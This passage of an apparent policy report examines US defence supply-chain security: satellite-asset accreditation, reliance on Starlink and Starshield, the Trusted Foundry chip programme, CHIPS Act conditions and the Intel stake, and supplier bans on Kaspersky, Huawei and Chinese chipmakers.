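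The Space Force uses the Infrastructure Asset Pre-Approval programme (IA-Pre) to address this kind of weakness. Previously, operators filled in a long security questionnaire each time they bid for a contract, and the Pentagon relied mostly on their answers. Under IA-Pre, an independent assessor checks a particular asset, such as a satellite, ground station or network control centre, against security controls from a NIST catalogue. These include who can log in, how the operator encrypts commands and how staff detect and recover from an attack. The Space Force's commercial satellite office reviews the results and puts approved assets on a list that buyers can use for later contracts.

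This form of accreditation resembles the testing of encryption modules more than a facility clearance. A company with dozens of satellites and ground stations must have each one assessed, but it does not have to repeat the assessments for every bid. The cost is easiest to justify for operators that sell a lot to the military. An inspection might have found the weak remote-access system in the KA-SAT network. However, a network can change after an inspection, so the programme also needs regular checks on approved assets.

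### Depending on Starlink

Elon Musk's company SpaceX operates most of the world's working satellites. Its Starlink network is by far the largest satellite internet network, and the company also sells a military version called Starshield. In 2024 the Pentagon raised the limit on its main contract programme for low-orbit satellite services from $900 million to $13 billion, and most of the early orders went to SpaceX. The military got a fast, worldwide network that would have taken it many years to build. Thousands of small satellites are also harder to destroy or jam than a few large ones.

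The purchasing rules do little to identify the risks of this arrangement. SpaceX is American, so the ownership test in section 2279 does not exclude it, and a network can pass a cybersecurity inspection even if one person can decide who may use it. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet with sea drones. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. At the time, SpaceX was providing much of the service in Ukraine without a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon signed one in 2023, which gave the government more say over the service.

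More government control did not end the uncertainty. On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian soldiers reported restrictions on Starshield, which they need to stay in contact with fast-moving drones. The disruption lasted about a day. In h.ua's *Збій Starshield 14 жовтня* (2026), a Ukrainian commander said his regiment lost several drones and other systems and that some missions failed. The outage came as President Trump was threatening to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine over its strikes on Russian oil refineries.

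Nobody accepted responsibility for the disruption. *Ukraine says SpaceX restricted Starlink services, disrupting military operations* (Butenko, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukrainian authorities blamed SpaceX. Musk replied that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports both this reply and an anonymous White House statement that the administration had nothing to do with the disruption. The Republican senator Thom Tillis said he would ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that the system was working again, but two days later President Volodymyr Zelensky said service had not fully recovered and called the outage a planned special operation.

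A technical fault is still possible. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the Pentagon pays for Starshield and SpaceX operates it, as PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026) explained. If Musk's account is right, the greater danger for Ukraine is a political decision in Washington, as it was with the satellite images in 2025. If the White House's denial is right and there was no fault, either the military acted without the White House or SpaceX restricted a service it says it does not control. Whichever explanation is right, Ukraine had no reliable way to learn what had happened while its drones were in the air.

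The uncertainty may hurt other American companies. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reported an American ally's complaint: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that security chiefs in the space industry called for clear service terms and more national control over satellite links. The EU is already planning its own network, IRIS², but it will have a few hundred satellites and will not be complete until the 2030s.

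Screening a supplier also does not control who else uses its service. In late November the Washington Post cited a source who said that Iran had used Starlink to command troops and operate attack drones after the United States disrupted Iran's normal communications. If this is correct, a network that American forces rely on also helped Iran attack them. To stop such use, SpaceX would have to identify and disconnect terminals that reach a hostile army through smugglers or intermediaries, and neither section 2279 nor IA-Pre was designed to make that happen.

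A government can usually put pressure on a supplier by threatening to stop buying from it, but that threat has little force here. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk said that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the statement. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Cancellation would have cost SpaceX a great deal of money, but no other company could have quickly replaced the services it provided to the government.

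Contracts would help more if they stated who may restrict a service, on what grounds and with how much notice, and required a record of each restriction for later inspection. But even a good contract cannot replace a missing competitor. Budget cuts in 2012 left the US government with a single American supplier of the sharpest satellite images. For military communications, keeping a second network in business is probably worth the extra cost, even if it looks wasteful while the first one works well.

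## Buying military chips only from accredited plants

The Pentagon depended on one supplier for its most advanced custom chips long before it depended on Starlink. From 2004 to 2015 it bought them from IBM, the only American-owned company that could make them under the Pentagon's security rules. IBM then transferred its chip factories to a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

### Why inspection is not enough

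A foreign factory that makes a military chip could alter it, copy the design or stop deliveries. Officials worry most about alteration because it is so hard to detect. At an October 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), Representative Jackie Speier imagined an American warship whose screens go dark in a crisis because the Chinese army had planted a kill switch in its radar five years earlier. She said such a switch could need as few as 1,000 transistors. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer, said the largest commercial chip then had 20 billion, so the switch would make up one transistor in 20 million.

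Factory tests check that a chip does what its designers intended, so they are unlikely to reveal a circuit that waits for a particular signal. If the trigger were a single 64-bit number, a machine testing a billion numbers a second could take 585 years to find it. A laboratory can examine the circuits directly, usually by stripping the chip layer by layer, but this destroys the chip, and the next one could be different. Hamilton said that the Pentagon could not really solve the problem by testing.

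He also pointed out that building a working kill switch requires detailed knowledge of the chip's design, though a saboteur who knew very little could still make a chip fail at random by damaging one transistor. Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign factory hid a kill switch in an American weapon. Counterfeit parts are much better documented. In 2012, Senate investigators reported about 1,800 suspected cases in military supplies, involving more than a million parts.

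### How the Trusted Foundry programme works

In 2003 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trustworthy chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme the next year. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. An NSA office managed a contract with IBM that gave the whole government access to the company's plants.

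In 2006 the programme expanded to firms with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits companies at each stage of production:

1. A design firm turns the chip's intended functions into a layout of circuits.
2. A mask maker produces the plates that carry the pattern for each layer.
3. A foundry uses the masks to print the circuits on silicon wafers.
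4. Packaging and testing firms cut up the wafers, enclose the chips and check that they work.

Each company needs a facility clearance and cleared staff. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, it must also keep a chain of custody, prevent tampering, protect the design from reverse engineering and ensure there is no reasonable threat of a supply disruption. A foreign-owned company can qualify if it accepts the remedies for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that its clearance requires.

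A Pentagon instruction of November 2012 requires covered military systems to use accredited suppliers for chips designed, made or adapted specially for military use. The rule does not apply to off-the-shelf chips, which make up the vast majority of those in American weapons. It therefore protects the chips whose designs reveal most about a weapon, but the same weapon may contain many off-the-shelf chips from factories that DMEA has never inspected.

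### IBM gives up its plants

When the first IBM contract ended, the Pentagon invited competing bids and received only IBM's. The Potomac Institute notes that the new agreement ran from 2014 to 2023 in one-year options because IBM would not accept a longer commitment. IBM was losing money on its chip business, about $750 million a year by one official's recollection. In October 2014 the company announced that it would transfer the business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based manufacturer owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it.

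The Pentagon had few good options. The president could have blocked the sale after a review by the investment screening committee, CFIUS, but IBM might then have closed the plants. Andre Gudger, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, told Congress that the government had no regulatory power to keep a company in a money-losing business. Defence contractors said that redesigning their chips for another supplier would take years and cost at least millions of dollars, and that no suitable supplier existed. The Pentagon estimated that a domestic foundry for slightly older chips would cost $500 million to $2 billion. With only military orders, most of it would probably have sat idle.

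The government chose to keep the plants working under their new owner. When the sale closed in July 2015, the government transferred IBM's contract to a GlobalFoundries subsidiary and gave the plants an interim clearance and an interim accreditation. An IBM unit that was not part of the sale continued to oversee security. Because the new owner was foreign, the Pentagon's security service added requirements on visitors, exports and joint business. The contract secured access until June 2017, with an option to extend, but it required the plants to stay accredited only until the end of March 2016. In November 2015 the Pentagon asked its departments to budget for lifetime stocks of the chips most at risk.

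At the time, 139 government programmes used the plants, and 120 of them needed trusted production. Gudger estimated that losing access would cost more than $1 billion, but a written answer after the hearing put the figure at hundreds of millions.

Marie Mak, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), blamed poor planning. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) explained that the Pentagon's strategy covered tampering and leaks but not the risk of relying on one company. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had called for urgent action in 2005, but the Pentagon did not start assessing alternatives until IBM announced its plans. GAO found that nobody could replace IBM's plants in the near term. Mak told the hearing she was not convinced that the new arrangement would secure access even for the next year.

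Access continued. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2016) listed both former IBM plants, in Vermont and New York. The American company onsemi later took over the New York plant, and onsemi (2024) announced that DMEA had accredited the plant under its new owner. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a new ten-year Pentagon contract worth up to $3.1 billion, with an initial award of $17.3 million. On the public evidence, the security arrangements seem to have contained the risk from Abu Dhabi's ownership. But they could not make GlobalFoundries invest in more advanced chips, which it stopped developing in 2018.

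### Too small a customer

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres. The number no longer matches any real measurement, but a smaller one still means a more advanced process. GlobalFoundries was developing a 7-nanometre process when it stopped competing to make the most advanced chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* quoted an industry group's earlier warning that a lack of accredited advanced foundries could cause a crisis for the Pentagon.

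DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process in March 2023, about five years after the company introduced it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had begun mass production at 3 nanometres, several generations ahead, in December 2022. The Pentagon had no plan at the time to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nanometres.

The number of accredited suppliers does not show this gap. It rose from 64 in August 2014 to 72 in October 2015 and reached 83 by September 2024, according to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*. But of the 22 accredited foundries in 2015, only the former IBM operation could make leading-edge chips. Industry officials told GAO that military programmes made little use of the other accredited suppliers.

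The Pentagon buys less than 1 per cent of the world's chips. In 2015 it was spending about $65 million a year on accredited services, or roughly 0.02 per cent of worldwide chip sales. At a 20 per cent profit margin, all the suppliers together would have earned $13 million a year. Estimates of the cost of adding protection for classified work to a commercial chip process range from $200 million to $5 billion. Even at the lowest figure, a company that won every order would have needed 15 years to recover its investment. These estimates are unreliable, but a company considering a factory worth $5 billion or more would be very unlikely to plan it around such a small customer.

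Small orders also make each chip expensive. Hamilton cited an estimate of more than $300 million to design a custom 10-nanometre chip. A phone maker that sells 100 million phones pays $3 a phone for the design, while a weapons programme that needs 10,000 chips pays $30,000 a chip. The Pentagon said it paid about the same as a commercial customer with a similarly small order, so accreditation added little to the price. Even so, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that leading chip companies no longer seek Pentagon business and sometimes avoid it.

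### Evidence about the chip

The Pentagon's alternative, which it calls quantifiable assurance, is to let a commercial plant make the chip and then judge the chip by records from its design and production. The idea grew out of a programme for jam-resistant military GPS receivers, which needed a chip that no accredited plant could make. The Pentagon refused to exempt the receivers from the purchase rule.

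The programme's managers responded with an analysis of how to limit the risks at a commercial plant, and officials approved it as a pilot. The designers also left the specifically military features out of the chip until after manufacture, so the State Department ruled that the chips leaving the factory were not on the munitions list. These approvals took more than two years, according to Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*.

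Modern chip factories already record each step in detail for quality control. Under measured assurance, independent reviewers search these records for signs of tampering or copying. If a batch of wafers sat idle for no clear reason, someone may have had time to tamper with it. If the factory made more chips than the customer ordered, it may have been copying the design. Reviewers also check the design files, because someone could add a hidden circuit before the factory receives them.

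The Pentagon tried the method on three chips designed by BAE Systems and Raytheon and made in Intel and GlobalFoundries plants. The companies already collected nearly all the data the reviewers wanted. The reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. But much of the work was manual, and the owners of licensed design components and software restricted what the companies could share.

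Congress liked the idea more than the Pentagon did. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) examined the preparations for the change. The department told the inspector general that it could not plan a transition until the new method had proved at least as protective as the old one. The Senate Armed Services Committee feared that no security method could pass such a test, so it ordered an independent review. Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, led the review panel of 27 experts, which reported in August 2023.

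The panel rejected the name "quantifiable assurance" because nobody can measure how safe a chip is. Reviewers can weigh evidence, but the pilot treated all threats as equally likely and produced no probability of sabotage. The panel also criticised the Pentagon for lacking clear goals, enough funding and a plan to cover off-the-shelf chips. The missing plan matters because the Pentagon still had little insight into the vast majority of its more than 200,000 suppliers, according to GAO (2025).

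The panel was just as critical of the older Trusted Foundry model, which it thought protected secrets but relied on the untested assumption that nobody had altered the chip. It also concluded that the government had concentrated on the safest stages of production, as its ratings for custom chips show.

| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the programme |
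| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the programme |
| Making masks and wafers | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging and testing | High | Medium to high |
| Configuring the chip and loading software | High | Depends on the programme |

These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of actual attacks, and some panel members came from the chip industry, which has an interest in lighter controls on factories. DMEA also accredits design, packaging and testing firms, so accreditation covers some of the riskier stages. But the panel is probably right about the most advanced factories. They are highly automated, and it would be extremely hard for an attacker to change a wafer without disturbing the production data.

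The panel recommended using both methods. A security clearance cannot prove that its holder did not tamper with the chip, but production records alone would not meet the rules on who may see classified information. Using both seems sensible for the most sensitive chips, but requiring both for every custom chip would drive away more suppliers. The accreditation rule remains in force. According to the chip company Rambus, under newer guidance the Pentagon considers possible sabotage at every stage from the first design requirements onward and allows technology from outside the trusted plants.

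### CHIPS Act money and its conditions

Measured assurance makes it easier to use an advanced commercial factory, but such a factory may be in Taiwan, where a war or blockade could stop deliveries. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip factories and equipment in the United States. Foreign companies can receive the money if they spend it on American facilities.

Recipients must accept limits for ten years on their business in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, a company generally may not increase the capacity of an advanced chip plant in those countries by more than 5 per cent. The limit for existing plants that make older chips is 10 per cent. A company can build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85 per cent of the output goes into products used in the host country. Recipients also may not conduct joint research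 or share technology with certain foreign entities if this raises national security concerns. If a company breaks these conditions, the government can demand that it return all the money it received.

The subsidy conditions matter most to companies with large factories in China, such as Samsung. Because the subsidies are worth far more than military chip orders, the conditions give the government influence over foreign plants that it could not reach as a buyer. It is hard to say how much expansion in China the conditions have prevented, since American export controls already restricted the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment there.

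### Secure Enclave and the stake in Intel

Congress also set aside $3.5 billion of the CHIPS Act money for Secure Enclave, a programme to make leading-edge chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Intel (2024) announced in September 2024 that it would receive up to $3 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that the government had handled the award outside the normal application process, after a dispute over which agency would be responsible. The award became final that November, along with a separate grant of nearly $7.9 billion for Intel's commercial factories. The government had cut the commercial grant from $8.5 billion because Secure Enclave had to come out of the same fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others*.

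Intel can offer the Pentagon much newer technology than GlobalFoundries can. It now mass-produces chips with its 18A process, roughly a 2-nanometre generation, and says that Secure Enclave builds on an earlier Pentagon programme to prepare that process for defence customers. There is little public information on how many military chips Intel has delivered.

In August 2025 the Trump administration received 9.9 per cent of Intel's shares, worth $8.9 billion at the time, in exchange for unpaid CHIPS Act grants and Secure Enclave money. By 15 July 2026 the stake was worth about $44.6 billion, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

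The deal also removed most of the government's control over how Intel used its commercial grant. Intel was to receive the money as it reached milestones in six projects, such as completing buildings and installing equipment. The Commerce Department deleted the remaining milestones and agreed to treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so the department immediately counted all six as complete. Intel no longer has to report progress on the deleted milestones. By April 2026 it had received the full amount, about 60 per cent of all factory grants paid out so far.

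Other recipients still have to meet their deadlines. By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all on time, but nine unfinished milestones were behind schedule. GAO was more worried that the Commerce Department had cancelled $7.8 billion of awards from an $11 billion research fund, including the one for a national semiconductor centre, without a detailed plan for meeting its legal duties. GAO warned that the delay could prolong American dependence on foreign suppliers, and the department agreed to prepare plans. The audit did not cover Secure Enclave.

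Intel is now in a similar position to IBM in 2014. It is the only American-owned manufacturer of the most advanced processors, and its foundry business is losing money. That business had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times what IBM was reportedly losing in a year. Outside customers provided only $293 million of its $5.8 billion in revenue. If Intel decided to sell its factories, the Pentagon could again have to choose between a new owner and no American supplier.

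The government has some protection that it lacked with IBM. Under the 2025 deal, it can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51 per cent. At July's share price, that purchase would cost the other shareholders billions of dollars, so Intel has a strong reason to keep control. But the option lasts only five years, while the Pentagon often needs the same chip for decades. The government also has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its shares give it little power to keep an unprofitable factory open.

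## Banning named suppliers: Kaspersky, Huawei and Chinese chipmakers

Accreditation covers the custom chips in American weapons but not the off-the-shelf chips, software and network equipment that agencies buy in far larger quantities. The government has increasingly excluded suppliers of these products by name. Every other company that sells to the government must then ensure that its products contain nothing from a banned supplier, which can be harder than proving that its own plant qualifies for accreditation.

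### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, makes antivirus software, which needs access to almost every file on a computer. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security directed most federal agencies to begin removing the company's products within 90 days. Explaining the order to Congress, a department official later said that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law let the intelligence services compel the company's help or intercept data crossing Russian networks. The concern was that Russia might use the software to get into federal computers even if the company did not want to cooperate.

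Kaspersky had about two months to respond before the department made its decision final in December. A few days later the president signed the defence act for fiscal 2018. From October 2018, section 1634 of the act banned all federal use of anything Kaspersky had developed, even in part. Unlike the directive, the ban was not limited to Kaspersky-branded products and did not exempt national security systems.

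Kaspersky said that federal agencies held licences for its software worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 per cent of its American subsidiary's annual sales. The damage to the company's reputation mattered much more. The retailer Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky software the same month the directive came out.

Kaspersky sued, arguing that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The government admitted that the statute singled out Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, decided in November 2018, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that it was not. The court gave most weight to whether the burden on Kaspersky was so disproportionate to the security purpose that the purpose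 looked like a pretext. Judge David Tatel found that the burden was not that disproportionate, because the government had stopped only its own use and everyone else could still buy the software. Kaspersky had suggested ordinary debarment as a milder alternative, but that would have blocked new contracts while leaving the installed software in place.

The court also compared the ban with punishments that legislatures had imposed in the past, such as barring former Confederates from the priesthood or communists from union office. Tatel described the ban as "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Kaspersky could still practise its trade around the world, and he reasoned that a lost reputation costs a company money but does not hurt it as it hurts a person. The court looked for evidence that Congress wanted to punish Kaspersky and found only a few remarks by one senator about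 protecting federal computers.

In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that officials had admitted having no conclusive evidence that it had ever helped anyone breach a government system. The court replied that Congress did not have to wait for harm. That seems right for software with such broad access, but it leaves a supplier with little protection as long as the government restricts only its own purchases. The constitutional ban on bills of attainder applies only to legislatures, so a company excluded by agency order has to rely on other legal arguments.

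In the best-known incident involving Kaspersky, newspapers reported in October 2017 that Russian hackers had used its software to find secret files on an NSA worker's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping them and said its software had copied the files because it detected malware. Section 1634 would not have prevented this, because it did not cover private computers. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling software or providing updates to American customers, and the company closed its American business.

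### Section 889 and Huawei

In the next year's defence act, Congress banned equipment from five Chinese companies. Section 889 covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when it is used for public safety or other security purposes.

Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying equipment or services that use the banned equipment as a substantial or essential component. Department of Defense contract rules issued in 2026 combine Part A with an earlier ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in certain nuclear and homeland defence systems.

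Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from signing contracts with any company that itself uses such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. An engineering firm that depends on a Huawei router in its Nairobi office could therefore become ineligible to design a post office in Ohio. The firm must make a reasonable inquiry into its own equipment but does not have to pay for an audit. Part B applies only to companies that contract directly with the government, so it does not cover their subcontractors' own networks.

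The government estimated that Part B would cost contractors about $12 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion each year after. Most of this was for checking equipment rather than replacing it. Even contractors with no Huawei equipment had to check, often in foreign offices that bought their own routers and cameras.

Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment was a larger problem for rural telephone companies, which had bought it because it was cheap. A separate 2020 law required companies that received federal subsidies to remove the equipment and promised to reimburse them. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but approved claims came to about $5 billion. For several years companies could expect only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved costs, and some said they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the remaining $3 billion in December 2024.

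Britain inspected Huawei's equipment before banning it from 5G networks. The inspections began in 2010 at a centre funded by Huawei and supervised by British intelligence. The centre found serious flaws in how Huawei wrote its software but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, which it estimated would cost up to £2 billion. New American export controls had forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials no longer believed they could manage the security risk of its future products.

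Huawei challenged section 889 as a bill of attainder, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit in February 2020.

### Section 5949 and the chips inside a server

From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 bars agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from three Chinese companies. They are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a foundry; ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes working memory; and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

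The FAR Council, made up of the four agencies that write federal purchasing rules, proposed the details in February 2026 in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The comment period ended in April, but the council had apparently not issued a final rule by early December.

Suppose a reseller offers an agency 200 servers from an American manufacturer. Each server's power supply contains a 50-cent controller chip.

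1. The reseller checks the Commerce Department's list of banned companies and the manufacturer's website. Neither says who made the chip, so the reseller asks the manufacturer for a certification.
2. The manufacturer bought the power supply complete from a Taiwanese company and has no list of the chips inside. It passes the question on.
3. The Taiwanese company knows the brand printed on the chip. The brand belongs to a design firm without a factory.
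4. The design firm knows which foundry made the chip. If the answer is SMIC, the agency may not buy the servers unless an exception or waiver applies. If the firm uses two foundries for the same chip, the answer can change from one batch to the next.

If the chip came from SMIC, the reseller has to disclose it in its bid, along with what it knows about the risks and any available substitutes. The agency can then choose another bidder, apply an exception or seek a waiver lasting up to two years. Commercial products with no available alternative are exempt until 23 December 2028. If the reseller finds no sign of a banned chip after a reasonable inquiry, it certifies this and can make the sale.

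A contractor that learns about a banned chip after winning the contract must report it within 72 hours, though the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. A reseller is protected from civil liability if it reports a chip in someone else's product on time. For the same protection, a manufacturer reporting its own product must also show that it made a thorough effort to remove the chip. This protection gives companies a good reason to admit mistakes. Agencies may keep equipment they bought before the deadline and continue to buy spare parts for it.

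The rule is stricter for critical systems, such as intelligence networks and weapons. A product for these systems can be ineligible because it uses another device that contains a banned chip. The council's example is a ground station that controls a drone containing such a chip. Section 5949 does not, however, affect a contractor's unrelated business, whereas Part B of section 889 does. The National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* discusses this difference.

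The council expects the rule to cost companies and the government $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Dividing its first-year estimates by the number of companies gives these averages.

| Task | Companies | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 550,000 | $352 |
| Checking products, direct contractors | 45,900 | $1,118 |
| Checking products, their suppliers | 229,500 | $380 |
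| Replacing products they resell or use | 2,295 | $50,000 |

The council's time estimates look too low. It allows a contractor an average of 12 hours to check everything it sells to the government, and a supplier four hours to check one product. A server contains hundreds of chips, so a manufacturer with dozens of models would need far longer unless its suppliers already kept good records. The council also says the 2,295 companies are 5 per cent of contractors and suppliers together, but they are 5 per cent of contractors alone. Five per cent of both groups would be 13,770.

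The cost of redesigning products is less clear. The council expects about 115 manufacturers to need new designs and puts the cost at $152 million, or $1.3 million each. But its totals come close to adding up only if the $152 million includes the $115 million for replacements, which would leave about $325,000 for each manufacturer. A company with a 20 per cent profit margin would need about $1.6 million in federal sales to recover the lower amount.

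The council decided not to require a hardware bill of materials, a list of every component in a product. That keeps the rule cheaper but makes certification depend on what suppliers know and are willing to disclose. The ban will probably keep CXMT and YMTC memory out of most government computers, because manufacturers usually choose memory suppliers directly. It will be much less reliable at keeping out small SMIC chips that come from several suppliers down the chain.

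Officials have not treated the named companies consistently. DLA Piper's *FAR proposed rule would prohibit certain semiconductor products and services* (2026) describes a Pentagon update that dropped YMTC and CXMT from a separate list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon withdrew the update within hours. Their removal would not have lifted the section 5949 ban, because Congress named both companies in the statute.

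### Orders without a new statute

Passing a law to ban each supplier is slow, so the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a procedure for excluding suppliers by order (41 U.S.C. § 1323). Suppliers can be excluded for supply chain risk, meaning the risk that an adversary could use a product to sabotage, subvert or spy on a government system.

The Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from seven agencies, investigates a supplier and can recommend an order. It must explain which milder measures it considered and why they would not be enough. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue the order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Orders from all three would exclude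 a company from the whole government.

Before any order, the company receives a confidential notice of the recommendation. The notice must give the criteria and information behind the recommendation, but only as far as national security and law enforcement allow. The company then has 30 days to argue against the recommendation or propose ways to reduce the risk. If the official issues the order anyway, the company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The government can show the judges classified evidence that the company never sees. A supplier may therefore have to answer an accusation without knowing the most important facts.

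The orders bind agencies and, where specified, contractors and subcontractors. Companies that do no government work need not remove anything, according to the regulation in the eCFR. Two related provisions, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, let an individual agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases. Quartz reported that the Pentagon invoked such powers against the American AI developer Anthropic in March 2026.

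The first order under section 1323 was announced in September 2025, nearly seven years after the law passed. In it, the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, which Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) describes as a Swiss cybersecurity and data protection company. The order had taken effect on 11 July and has no end date. It requires intelligence agencies to stop buying Acronis products and remove any they have. Contractors may not supply them to these agencies under new or modified contracts, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

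The published order gave no reason, as the National Law Review noted. Acronis may have received one in private, but its other customers could not tell whether the problem lay in the software, the owners or something else. A short public explanation would help them decide whether to keep using the software, and would make it easier to tell a sound order from a mistaken one.

### Micron and China's approved lists

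China has used similar powers against American suppliers. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. These operators can include telecommunications, transport and finance companies. The agency did not publish technical evidence for its finding.

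Micron estimated that the decision put at risk about half of its sales to companies based in China, or a little over a tenth of its worldwide revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had not recovered. It would keep selling chips for cars and phones there.

The review looks like retaliation. The United States had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Congress passed section 5949 that December. Micron was also a convenient target, because Chinese customers could buy memory from South Korean companies or from CXMT and YMTC instead. But Beijing had its own reasons to want fewer American chips in important networks, so it might eventually have imposed a ban even without the American ones.

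China also favours domestic suppliers through accreditation. In December 2023 a state testing centre published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems, all from Chinese companies, including Huawei and the state-backed chip designer Phytium. American processors and Microsoft's Windows were not on the list. Under purchasing guidelines, government bodies above the township level were to require products that met this standard. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China, but mostly from private customers and manufacturers that export computers.

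An approved list helps domestic industry more than a ban on a few suppliers, because it guarantees customers to the companies on it. It can also leave agencies with slower or less mature products. China accepted that drawback partly because American export controls had shown that it could not rely on foreign chips. The American bans probably reduce the quality of what agencies can buy much less, because agencies can still choose among suppliers in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

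### What the bans have prevented

The bans have removed equipment, but it is much harder to show that this prevented an attack. In November 2017 officials told Congress that about 15 per cent of the agencies that had checked their systems had found Kaspersky software. The government has published no case in which Kaspersky software on a federal computer or a hidden circuit in an SMIC chip gave a foreign service access, though the absence of such cases is also what one would expect if the bans work. The best argument for the bans is that a foreign government can order a supplier to send a harmful update years after an inspection found nothing wrong. This argument is strong for antivirus software and network equipment, which receive frequent updates and handle sensitive data, but weaker for a simple power controller with no network connection.

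Evasion is easiest when one company puts its name on another's product. In 2019 prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with selling Chinese surveillance equipment to the armed forces and other customers as American-made. The government had paid the company more than $20 million since 2010. Investigators became involved after an airman noticed Chinese characters on the screen of a body camera. Section 889 made such sales riskier for dishonest resellers, but agencies that rely on certificates still need to inspect some of the products they buy.

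Foreign spies can also use equipment from approved suppliers. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies in the United States. They exploited known flaws in network equipment, including routers made by the American company Cisco. Removing Huawei equipment, at a cost of $5 billion, closes off one route for spies but would not have fixed those flaws.

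On this evidence, Part A of section 889 is easier to justify than Part B. Part A keeps risky equipment out of government systems, while much of the spending under Part B goes to offices that handle no government data. Part B does press companies worldwide to avoid Huawei, which may have been one of its purposes. The case for section 5949 depends on how officials use the waivers. If they concentrate on memory, processors and parts that connect to a network, they can get most of the security benefit without making every manufacturer trace every 50-cent chip.

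### DeepSeek

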